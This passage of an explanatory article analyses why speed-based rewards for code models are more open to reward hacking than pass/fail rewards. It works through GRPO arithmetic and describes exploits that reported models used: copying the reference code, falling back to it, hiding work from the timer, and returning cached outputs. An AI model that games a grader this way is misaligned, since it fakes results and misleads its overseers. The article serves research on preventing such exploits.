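# Why measured-speed rewards are more fragile than pass/fail test rewards

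## How code models are rewarded for correctness and for speed

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can check answers by running them. For example, a script can run the model's sorting program on a few lists and check whether they come out sorted.

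Trainers commonly use two kinds of reward for code. A pass/fail reward takes one of two values, depending only on whether the program passes a fixed set of tests. A speed reward is a number computed from the program's measured runtime, and trainers usually give it only if the program also passes a correctness check. They use speed rewards mostly to train models to write kernels, small programs that each run one computation on a graphics processor (GPU). AI systems spend much of their computing time running kernels, so faster kernels save money and electricity.

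### One task, from prompt to timing

Much of the research on kernel-writing models uses the same set of tasks. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 of them. Each task gives the model a working program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asks for a replacement that produces the same outputs in less time. The given program is the reference program: it defines the right answer and also sets the time to beat. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, another hundred contain a short sequence of operations that a good programmer could merge into one kernel, and fifty contain a complete neural network. (Some later descriptions, such as the one in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), add a fourth level with models from Hugging Face.)

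One of the single-operation tasks is to multiply two matrices. Matrix A has 256 rows and 131,072 columns, and matrix B has 131,072 rows and 256 columns, so each number in the 256-by-256 result is a sum of 131,072 products. The reference program does this in one line, `torch.matmul(A, B)`. Ouyang and colleagues show a model's answer written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. It uses the straightforward method of giving each of the 65,536 output numbers its own GPU thread, which loops through the products and adds them up. A better kernel would load blocks of both matrices into the chip's small, fast memory and reuse them, a technique called tiling.

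Beating the reference on this task is hard because PyTorch's one line calls an expert-tuned library kernel. When Ouyang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model examples of good kernels, the kernels it wrote used tiling on 77% of the matrix-multiplication tasks but were still slower than PyTorch.

The harness is the code that runs a candidate program, checks its output and times it. To check correctness, KernelBench's harness generates five sets of random inputs of the prescribed size, runs the reference and the candidate on them and compares the results. The check has to allow small numerical differences because computers round as they add, so two correct programs that add 131,072 products in different orders will get slightly different sums.

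If the candidate passes, the harness runs it three times to warm up the GPU, then takes the mean runtime of 100 more runs. It times the reference in the same way. The speedup is the reference's runtime divided by the candidate's, so a value below 1 means the candidate is slower. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds, a candidate that takes 1 millisecond has a speedup of 2, and one that takes 4 milliseconds has a speedup of 0.5.

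KernelBench checks each kernel on a sample of five inputs because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output (this follows from Turing's halting problem). Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger sample would help by running 100 generated kernels on both five inputs and 100. The extra inputs caught no additional errors: the 50 correct kernels passed every time, the 19 that computed wrong values failed every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned a result of the wrong shape. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but the kernels came from off-the-shelf models that nobody had trained against the check.

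KernelBench is an evaluation that uses a metric called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold p. With p set to 1, a kernel that is ten times faster than the reference counts the same as one that is 10% faster. Researchers who trained models on such tasks generally used the speedup ratio itself as the reward instead. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes speedup over a baseline as the commonly used reward in earlier work on CUDA.

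### What a program earns

Pass/fail rewards are possible on these tasks too. In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language that resembles Python. A program earned 1 if it was really Triton code and its output matched the PyTorch reference, within a tolerance, on all test cases, and 0 otherwise. Runtime did not affect the reward, so on the matrix task, a plain kernel and a tiled one that runs four times as fast would both earn 1.

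The best-documented speed reward is the one that Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used to train a model of that name. The score $S$ of a kernel is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{cand}}} & \text{if the kernel passes the correctness check} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where $t_{\text{ref}}$ is the runtime of the reference program and $t_{\text{cand}}$ is the runtime of the candidate. The fraction is the speedup. A correct kernel therefore earns 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earns nothing, however fast it runs. A correct kernel at half the reference's speed gets 0.8, one that ties with the reference gets 1.3, and one that runs twice as fast gets 2.3.

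Baronio and colleagues chose the 0.3 bonus for correctness by trial and error. In small-scale runs with a bonus of 1.0, the reward levelled off and then fell, as the model concentrated on producing correct kernels and did little to make them faster. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. They also tried rewarding intermediate steps such as successful compilation, and got kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily work. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's chips, does reward compilation, however. It gives 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 more for speed.

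Kevin was trained from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 KernelBench tasks, half of them single operations and half short sequences of operations. In the simpler version of the training, the model wrote 16 kernels per task, and each kernel's reward was its score. In the final version, the model made 16 parallel attempts at each task. Each attempt had four rounds, with feedback from the harness after every round so that the model could revise its work. A kernel's reward then also included the scores of later kernels in the same attempt, multiplied by 0.4 for each round between them. For example, a failed kernel followed by one scoring 2.3 would still receive 0.92 from the later score.

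Baronio and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 tasks it had not seen in training, giving it 16 attempts of eight rounds each and keeping the fastest correct kernel. It produced at least one correct kernel on 82% of tasks, against 56% for the untrained QwQ-32B, and its mean speedup over PyTorch was 1.10, against 0.53. So the reward broadly worked as intended, although the average speed gain was modest.

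### From rewards to an update

A reward on its own does not tell the training algorithm what to do, since a score of 1.3 could be excellent on one task and poor on another. Both AutoTriton and Kevin use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO draws a group of samples for the same task and compares them with one another. Each sample gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

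$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

The algorithm then makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, within limits on how far a single update can go.

Suppose the model writes four programs for the matrix task, and the reference takes 2 milliseconds. One program gives wrong output. The second is the plain kernel, which is correct but needs 4 milliseconds. The third contains no new kernel at all and just calls `torch.matmul` again. The fourth is a good tiled kernel that needs 1 millisecond. (The timings are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

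Without a filter for copied code, a pass/fail reward gives the four programs 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The failing program gets an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73, and each passing program gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58. Kevin's formula, also without a filter, gives rewards of 0, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.3, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.834.

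| Program | Runtime | Pass/fail reward | Pass/fail advantage | Speed reward | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | not timed | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.32 |
| Plain kernel | 4 ms | 1 | +0.58 | 0.8 | −0.36 |
| Copy of the reference | 2 ms | 1 | +0.58 | 1.3 | +0.24 |
| Tiled kernel | 1 ms | 1 | +0.58 | 2.3 | +1.44 |

The plain kernel is correct, so pass/fail training would reinforce it as strongly as the tiled kernel. Speed training discourages it because the other programs in the group did better.

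In GRPO, if all four programs pass or all four fail, every pass/fail reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, whereas a speed reward still separates four correct programs by their runtimes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the updates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the standard deviation is small when nearly all or nearly none of the answers are correct, which makes the advantages larger. If only one of the four programs had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 instead of +0.58.

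### Why trainers pay for speed

In ordinary programming tasks, correct code is often the whole goal. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. Kernel* that PyTorch can already multiply matrices correctly, so a new kernel is worth having only if it is faster. A pass/fail reward does not measure speed, and it gives full reward even to a program that passes every test by copying the reference.

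In early runs with a smaller model, Baronio and colleagues often saw the model copy the PyTorch code outright or wrap it in a fallback, so they changed their harness to give such answers zero. For the same reason, Li and colleagues made AutoTriton's reward depend on whether the answer is written in Triton. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists calling the original operator as one of six tricks that appeared in training.

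Filtering out the copies doesn't make the remaining kernels fast, either. When Liu and colleagues evaluated AutoTriton on KernelBench's short sequences of operations, 30.6% of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used both rewards in one pipeline, first giving a reward of 1 for a working kernel and 0 for anything else, then rewarding kernels according to speedup. The median speedup across KernelBench's tasks was 1.09 after the pass/fail stage and 1.33 after a further stage of ordinary GRPO on speed. Some of that gain may come from the additional training rather than from the speed reward.

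Reward hacking occurs when training produces strategies that raise the reward without solving the intended task. An exploit is a single program that earns reward through a flaw in the harness or the correctness check, without doing the intended work better.

Rewarding speed reduces the incentive to copy the reference, since a copy stays at a speedup of about 1 while an honest solution, which gets its score by doing the required computation, can go higher. But models trained on speed have also produced false speedups, and four differences between the two rewards help explain why. First, a pass/fail reward stops at 1, while a speedup has no upper limit because the runtime in its denominator can shrink towards zero. Second, all passing programs get the same pass/fail reward, so an exploit can at best tie with an honest solution, whereas a speed reward ranks whichever program appears fastest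 above all the others. Third, a pass/fail reward depends on outputs that the harness can compare with known answers, but a speed reward also depends on a clock reading that the program can influence while it runs. Fourth, a pass/fail reward depends only on correctness, while under a speed reward, once a program passes the correctness check, all further reward comes from a shorter runtime.

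## How one extreme speedup distorts a training update

Because a speedup has no upper limit, a short runtime measurement can earn a very large reward. If the reference takes 1 millisecond and the harness measures 10 microseconds for the candidate, the speedup is 100. If it measures 1 microsecond, the speedup is 1,000.

Real computations have a minimum runtime. In the matrix task above, the two input matrices hold 67 million numbers, or 268 million bytes at four bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads a little over 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so fetching the inputs takes about 80 microseconds. A reading of 10 microseconds on that task would have to be wrong, but the speedup formula doesn't enforce this minimum and would still turn the reading into reward.

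Some large speedups are real, though. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and its reference program does this as a full matrix multiplication. The CUDA-L1 model of Li and colleagues wrote a version that used only one multiplication per output number and ran 64 times as fast. The size of a measured speedup therefore isn't enough to show whether it is real.

Dividing by the measured runtime also makes ordinary timing noise raise the average speedup. Suppose a candidate is exactly as fast as the reference, and the timer is equally likely to read 20% too low or 20% too high. The two speedups are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/1.2 = 0.83, which average about 1.04, even though the two measured runtimes average to the true runtime. If the timer is off by a fraction $x$ in either direction, the average speedup is $1/(1-x^2)$, which is 1.01 for errors of 10% and 1.33 for errors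 of 50%.

For everyday noise this bias is small, and a harness can reduce it further by averaging the runtimes before dividing, as KernelBench's does over 100 runs. Averaging the ratios instead, as Li and colleagues did for CUDA-L1, leaves the bias in place no matter how many rounds are run. The asymmetry matters more for large errors. If a program runs as fast as the reference, a runtime reading ten times too long lowers its reward by 0.9, while one ten times too short raises it by 9. Li and colleagues still occasionally saw what they call "spurious large speedups" when each evaluation had a GPU to itself, so extreme readings can occur without an exploit.

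### One exploit among sixteen samples

This example is constructed, but its details are realistic. A model writes 16 programs for one task, as in the simpler version of Kevin's training, and each program is scored with Kevin's formula. Eight programs fail the correctness check and earn 0. Seven are legitimate solutions with a speedup of 1.2, so they earn 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 each. The last is an exploit that the harness measures as 18 times faster than the reference, so it earns 18.3.

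The figure of 18 is the overall speedup measured for an early version of CUDA-L1. Of its 250 generated programs, 82 ran work where the harness's clock did not register it. Most of the programs did not use this trick, so the measured speedups of the 82 that did were presumably higher than 18.

The mean reward of the group is (7 × 1.5 + 18.3) / 16 = 1.8. That is more than any honest solution earned. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

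$$\sigma^2 = \frac{8 \times 1.8^2 + 7 \times 0.3^2 + 16.5^2}{16} = \frac{25.92 + 0.63 + 272.25}{16} = 18.675$$

The exploit alone contributes 91% of the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 4.32, and each program's advantage is its difference from the mean divided by 4.32. The table compares these results with those for a group in which an eighth honest solution replaces the exploit, and with those for a pass/fail reward on the original group.

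| Programs | Speed reward | Advantage | Advantage with an eighth honest solution instead | Pass/fail advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | 0 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 honest solutions | 1.5 | −0.07 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 exploit | 18.3 | +3.82 | (absent) | +1.00 |

The exploit gets nearly four times the reinforcement that an honest solution gets in the clean group. The seven honest solutions, correct kernels that are each 20% faster than PyTorch, now score slightly below the group average. Their advantage falls from +1 to just below zero, so training pushes the model very gently away from them. Training now reinforces only the exploit, and the pressure against the failures drops by more than half.

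Under pass/fail, the exploit is still a problem because training reinforces it as much as it does a real solution. But it doesn't harm the seven real solutions, which get +1 whether or not the eighth passing program is an exploit.

The larger the false reading, the further the honest solutions fall. A reading of 3 would leave them at +0.66 and a reading of 10 at +0.08. They drop below zero once the false reading exceeds 13.2, because the group mean then passes 1.5.

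GRPO limits how far an update can move the model's probabilities, but the limit offers little protection against an extreme speedup. It acts on the ratio between a text's new probability and its probability when it was sampled, and that ratio is exactly 1 on the first gradient step after sampling. Baronio and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch, so the first step applied the full advantage.

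In Kevin's final version, with four rounds per attempt, an exploit also raises the rewards of the kernels before it. Suppose the first three kernels of an attempt fail and the fourth is an exploit that scores 18.3. With a discount factor of 0.4 per round, the three failed kernels receive rewards of 1.17, 2.93 and 7.32. If an attempt instead has four legitimate kernels, each scoring 1.5 for a speedup of 1.2, the first kernel receives the highest reward, 1.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064) = 2.44. Two of the three failed kernels would therefore receive more than any of the legitimate ones.

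### The limit that normalization sets

If the exploit in the example had been measured at a speedup of 100 instead of 18, its advantage would have risen only from 3.82 to 3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantage of any single sample at $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ samples.

To see why, let $d$ be the distance of one sample's reward from the group mean. Distances from a mean always add up to zero, so those of the other $G-1$ samples add up to $-d$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $-d/(G-1)$ each, and it is then $d^2/(G-1)$. The variance therefore can't be smaller than

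$$\sigma^2 \geq \frac{1}{G}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{G-1}$$

and taking the square root gives $|d|/\sigma \leq \sqrt{G-1}$. An outlier pulls the standard deviation up along with itself. For 16 samples the ceiling is 3.87, and for the 64 samples per task in Kevin's four-round version it is 7.94. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the variance, which lowers the ceiling for 16 samples to 3.75.)

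Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. They also show that as one reward grows without limit, the advantage of every other sample approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, and the differences among those samples vanish. In the example, the advantages of an honest solution and a failure differ by 2 in the clean group, by 0.35 when the exploit's reward is 18, and by only 0.06 when it is 100. At that point the model learns almost nothing from the group about the difference between a working kernel and a broken one.

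Dividing by the standard deviation therefore limits the exploit's weight, but it loses information from the other 15 samples. One fix is to compare each reward with the median, which a single outlier barely changes. *MC-GRPO* (2026) does this for training with small groups and replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. In the 16-sample group, the median and the median absolute deviation are both 0.75. The honest solutions return to +1 and the failures to −1, but the exploit now gets (18.3 − 0.75) / 0.75 = +23.4.

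Li, Tian and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable for any method of the same form. Such methods subtract the same baseline from every reward, one that an outlier can't move, and divide all the results by one common number. If that number stays moderate, the outlier's weight grows without limit. If the number grows enough to limit the outlier's weight, it shrinks all the other weights towards zero. The researchers instead pass each distance from the baseline through a curve that flattens out for large values. This improved on the method they started from in mathematics, summarization and tool use, but they didn't test it on kernels.

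Trainers of kernel models have mostly dealt with outliers by changing the reward. *CUDA Agent* lists outliers among its reasons for abandoning raw speedup as the reward, and *AMDKernelVault* and *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) both bound the speed term, partly to keep extreme readings from dominating.

### Updates without the division

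Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the update even without an exploit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which is about recommendation systems, points out that if all rewards in a group tie except one that is slightly higher, the higher one gets the maximum advantage however small its lead. If 15 of 16 legitimate kernels measure 1.20 and the other measures 1.21, that one gets an advantage of +3.87, slightly more than the exploit got in the example, for a difference that may be only timing noise.

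*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on writing tasks. Leaving out the division improved the results when the reward was a continuous, noisy score from a learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. Measured speedups are closer to the continuous, noisy kind, though the experiments did not include them. A pass/fail reward avoids the problem because any two rewards in a group are either equal or 1 apart, so small timing errors never affect the advantages.

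Several training methods do leave the division out. One is Turn-level Reinforce-Leave-One-Out (TRLOO), which Liu and colleagues developed for Dr. Kernel. It compares each sample with the mean of the other samples and uses the difference as it stands:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the whole group. In Dr. Kernel's multi-round training, $r_i$ is a sum of the current and later rewards. Liu and colleagues introduced the method because including a sample in its own baseline partly cancels that sample's contribution, which shrinks the average update by a factor of $1 - 1/G$. They also wanted rare successes on hard tasks to produce a larger learning signal, but the same formula also gives a larger signal to a rare false reading.

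Leaving a sample out of its own baseline changes little in a group of 16, where it multiplies every advantage by 16/15, as the right-hand side of the equation shows. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the more general point that these methods differ in how they treat the standard deviation, while the choice of baseline only rescales the advantages. The next table shows the effect on the constructed group as the exploit's reading grows.

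| Exploit's reading | Exploit, with division | Honest, with division | Exploit, leave-one-out | Honest, leave-one-out | Failed, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +2.54 | +0.66 | +2.6 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| 10 | +3.70 | +0.08 | +9.6 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| 18 | +3.82 | −0.07 | +17.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 100 | +3.87 | −0.22 | +99.6 | −5.8 | −7.4 |

Without the division, the gap between honest solutions and failures stays at 1.6 however large the exploit's measured speedup is, so the update still distinguishes correct solutions from failures. But the exploit's advantage now rises one for one with its speedup. At a measured speedup of 18, its advantage is 22 times what an honest solution gets in the clean group, and at 100 it is about 125 times. The honest solutions' advantages also fall much further in absolute terms than they do with the division.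 With the exploit at 100, a correct, faster kernel gets an advantage of −5.8, so training discourages it several times more strongly than the clean group would have discouraged a failure, at −0.8.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters far less for pass/fail rewards. The standard deviation of a group of zeros and ones is at most 1/2, so leaving out the division can only make the advantages smaller. For the extreme case of a single success or a single failure, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this reduces them by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A passing program's leave-one-out advantage cannot exceed 1. With speed rewards, the standard deviation has no upper limit, and leaving out the division in the example multiplies the exploit's advantage by more than four.

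Trainers often limit the overall size of the update. Baronio and colleagues, for instance, capped the gradient norm at 0.05 to keep Kevin's training stable. Such a limit shrinks every part of the update by the same factor, so if an exploit accounts for most of the gradient, it still does after the scaling.

A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group's weight in the update is then proportional to its share of the batch's reward variance. With speed rewards, an exploit on one task can therefore affect the others. Kevin's batches held eight tasks. If seven of them produced the clean group from the example and one produced the group with the exploit, the batch's standard deviation would be 1.68. The exploit would get +9.8, and the honest solutions in the seven clean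 groups would get +0.45 instead of +1. The group with the exploit would account for 83% of the batch's variance.

Legitimate differences in achievable speedup between tasks have a similar effect. The diagonal-matrix task, where a good solution runs 64 times as fast, produces far larger undivided advantages than a task where experts struggle to gain 20%. *CUDA Agent*, which does not use GRPO's groups, reports a bias toward easy kernels as its other objection to the raw speedup.

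In Liu and colleagues' comparison, TRLOO produced more kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch than a version that subtracted the ordinary group mean. It also kept improving after the other version levelled off at around 200 steps. Neither version divided by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not test the effect of that division. Both versions also used a filter against exploits and capped speedups at 3, because rare timing artifacts would otherwise have produced excessive rewards. The cap removes most of the growth in the table.

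### When every honest attempt fails

The comparison with pass/fail depends on there being honest solutions in the group. In the example, seven of them passed alongside the exploit. Under a pass/fail reward, if $k$ of $G$ programs pass, each passing program's advantage is

$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* derives this formula, and *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) gives the same result in terms of the pass rate. With 16 samples, the formula gives 1 when eight programs pass, 1.73 when four pass, and 2.65 when two pass. When only one passes, it gives $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, which equals the ceiling from before.

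If every honest attempt fails and one exploit passes, the exploit gets the maximum advantage under either reward. The size of its speedup makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation gives 15 zeros and one 18.3 the same advantages as 15 zeros and one 1. The lack of an upper limit on speedup therefore can't explain reward hacking in such groups.

Baronio and colleagues seem to have run into this situation before they settled on the model that became Kevin. They first tried smaller models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That model copied PyTorch's code, kept it as a fallback, or defined its new program as an empty extension of the reference program, which then did all the computation. It never learned to write kernels. They think this happened because the model could rarely produce a correct kernel of its own, so the hacked ones were probably the only programs with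 a positive reward, and normalization then reinforced them disproportionately.

A copy of the reference earns about 1.3 under Kevin's formula. In a group with 15 failures, it gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as an exploit at 18 or 100 would get. A pass/fail reward without a filter for copies would give it the same advantage. The explanation fits the arithmetic, but Baronio and colleagues offer it as a likely cause and don't test it with a run that omits the division by the group's standard deviation.

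They responded by switching to QwQ-32B, alongside the stricter filters, expecting a stronger model to write enough legitimate kernels to compete with the exploits. But on 44 of the 100 evaluation tasks, the untrained QwQ-32B wrote no correct kernel in 16 attempts of eight rounds each. In training on tasks that hard, a single exploit that got past the filters could still get the largest advantage, whether the reward counted speed or only correctness.

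## Why an exploit keeps its lead over honest solutions

As a model improves, groups in which every honest attempt fails become rarer. Once honest solutions are common, a pass/fail reward gives an exploit no lead over them. Under a speed reward, an exploit whose measured speed exceeds the hardware's limit stays ahead however fast the honest kernels become.

The update rule affects how quickly this lead makes exploits more frequent. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three rules under a deliberately exploitable reward. A leave-one-out rule was vulnerable at every model size. GRPO was the most consistently resistant because its normalization dilutes extreme rewards, but its reward hacking rate was still 48–53%.

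### The odds after training

Trainers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the answers that the trained model writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. An unchanged model has a divergence of 0. With the original model written as $\pi_0$ and the trained one as $\pi$, training then maximizes

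$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard solution. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, makes the best probability for an answer $y$ proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. Dividing this expression for an exploit $E$ by the one for an honest solution $H$ gives the odds between them:

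$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{\pi^*(H)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(H)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{R_E - R_H}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the original odds by the exponential factor. Under pass/fail the two rewards are equal, so the factor is exp(0) = 1. With the speedups of 18 and 1.2 from the earlier example, the rewards differ by 16.8, so at β = 1 the factor is exp(16.8), or about 20 million. If there is initially one exploit for every million honest solutions, exploits outnumber honest solutions 20 to 1 after training.

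The next table gives the factor for several exploits, each competing with an honest solution at 1.2.

| β | Pass/fail | Exploit at 1.3 | Exploit at 3 | Exploit at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 20 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 66 million | about $10^{73}$ |
| 0.01 | 1 | 22,000 | about $10^{78}$ | about $10^{730}$ |

With a weak penalty, the exploit only has to measure faster than the honest solutions, even if the difference isn't extreme. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained chat models with a default β of 0.005. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the models' reward but improved their answers according to a separate judge. The rewards came from a learned model with its own scale, so these β values don't carry over directly to speedups, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume trainers use β = 1.

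Suppose 90% of the original model's answers fail, 9.9% are honest solutions and 0.1% are exploits. At β = 0.1, the pass/fail optimum is 99% honest solutions and 1% exploits. The exploits' share has grown tenfold because failures have nearly disappeared, but the ratio of honest solutions to exploits is still 99 to 1. If a speed reward instead scores honest solutions at 1.2 and exploits at only 2, the optimum is 97% exploits.

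The same exponential also favours a kernel at 1.3 over one at 1.2 when both are honest, which is what the trainers want from a speed reward. It favours a kernel just as much when its lead comes from an exploit.

The formula isn't exact for GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ amounts to replacing β with βσ. In the earlier group of 16, σ was 4.32, so as a rough guide the factor at β = 1 falls from 20 million to about 49. This reduction is temporary, because as exploits take over, the rewards within a group become more alike, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens. Under pass/fail, the factor is 1 whatever σ is.

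### Why equal rewards don't remove exploits

A factor of 1 preserves the original odds, so if the original model writes three exploits for every honest solution, the pass/fail optimum keeps that ratio. Actual training can make it worse, because the more common kind of passing program supplies more of the samples that training reinforces. In the simplest model of training, with one adjustable score (a logit) per kind of program and no penalty, the logarithm of the odds changes at a rate proportional to

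$$p_E A_E - p_H A_H$$

where $p_E$ and $p_H$ are the current shares of exploits and honest solutions, and $A_E$ and $A_H$ are their advantages. Under pass/fail the advantages are equal, so whichever kind is more common pulls ahead. In the group of 16, with one exploit and seven honest solutions, the expression is −0.38 and the exploit loses ground. With that group's speed rewards it is +0.27, so the exploit gains even though honest solutions outnumber it seven to one.

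In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), exploits started as the majority of accepted answers and grew to nearly all of them. Before training with GRPO, a flawed checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, but only 30.5% of all answers were correct, so 56.2% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, only 2.2% were correct, and 97.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. All five repetitions changed in the same direction. The runs were short, at 320 sampled answers each. A second starting mixture also had a majority of wrong answers among those accepted, so the experiments don't show whether an honest majority would have kept its lead.

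*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution about pass/fail rewards. It predicts that when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, the model will collapse onto fewer and fewer passing outputs. A pass/fail reward does nothing to ensure that those outputs are honest.

### Picking the best of many samples

An exploit can also win without any training. A developer can have a model write many kernels and keep the one with the best score, as Baronio and colleagues did when they evaluated Kevin. If a share $p$ of the samples are exploits that outrank all honest work, the chance that the best of $n$ samples is an exploit is

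$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 15% for 16 samples, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. Under pass/fail selection, if half the samples are honest solutions, 1% are exploits and the developer picks at random among those that pass, the chosen program is an exploit one time in 51, or 2%. Drawing more samples doesn't change that.

More samples also produce a better honest kernel, so some selection is worthwhile. Suppose honest speedups spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, 1% of samples are exploits, and an exploit is worth nothing to the user. The average true value of the selected kernel is then

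$$0.99^n \left(0.5 + \frac{n}{n+1}\right)$$

This rises from 0.99 with one sample to 1.28 with seven or eight, then falls to 0.78 with 64 and 0.11 with 256, while the measured speedup of the selected kernel keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold and treats the effect as a winner's curse, the tendency of a winning bid to be an overestimate. It also describes cases where the true reward only rises, only falls, or falls before it rises, so a flawed score doesn't always produce this curve.

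A softer rule samples the candidates at random, favoring higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models and found only a modest benefit. The rule would help even less against a large false speedup. The flattest setting in those tests weighted each candidate by exp(score/2). Applied to raw speedups, that weighting would still select one exploit with a measured speedup of 18 over 63 honest kernels at 1.2 in about 99% of draws.

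Picking the best of $n$ samples can make any output at most $n$ times as likely, a limit that training lacks. If an exploit appears once in a million samples, the best of 64 will be that exploit at most 64 times in a million. The KL divergence from the original model can't exceed $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for 64 samples. Wahi (2026) uses this bound in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its original probability and the number of draws.

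That protection is weaker when an agent repeatedly revises its best program so far, because a program selected on one false reading can become the starting point for all later revisions. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports several implausibly large speedups from such a process. One kernel returned stored outputs after its first run and still passed the correctness check.

Picking the fastest program also selects lucky timings. Suppose 64 kernels are equally fast and the readings vary with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the lowest reading will be about 12% below the true runtime, because the lowest of 64 normal draws is typically about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean.

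Careful timing makes this a small problem. *KernelShift* (2026) found that timing the same code again changed the result by only 0.2%, and that measuring selected kernels on new machine instances changed their speedups by a median of about 1%. Very short kernels are noisier, so *OptiML* (2026) discards improvements below a minimum size. *Warpline* (2026) sets the minimum from the current kernel's timings. If they range from 0.98 to 1.02 milliseconds around a median of 1, a new version must be more than 2% faster.

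Luck affects test-based scores too. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) searched for good ways to combine small code-writing models and scored each combination by the programming problems it solved. The scores fell by 5–7% when averaged over five runs. Repeating a measurement exposes a lucky result because the luck is unlikely to recur, but an exploit of the harness can produce the same false reading every time.

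### Rare exploits with extreme readings

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a model from drifting too far towards an exploit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail to do so when rewards have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

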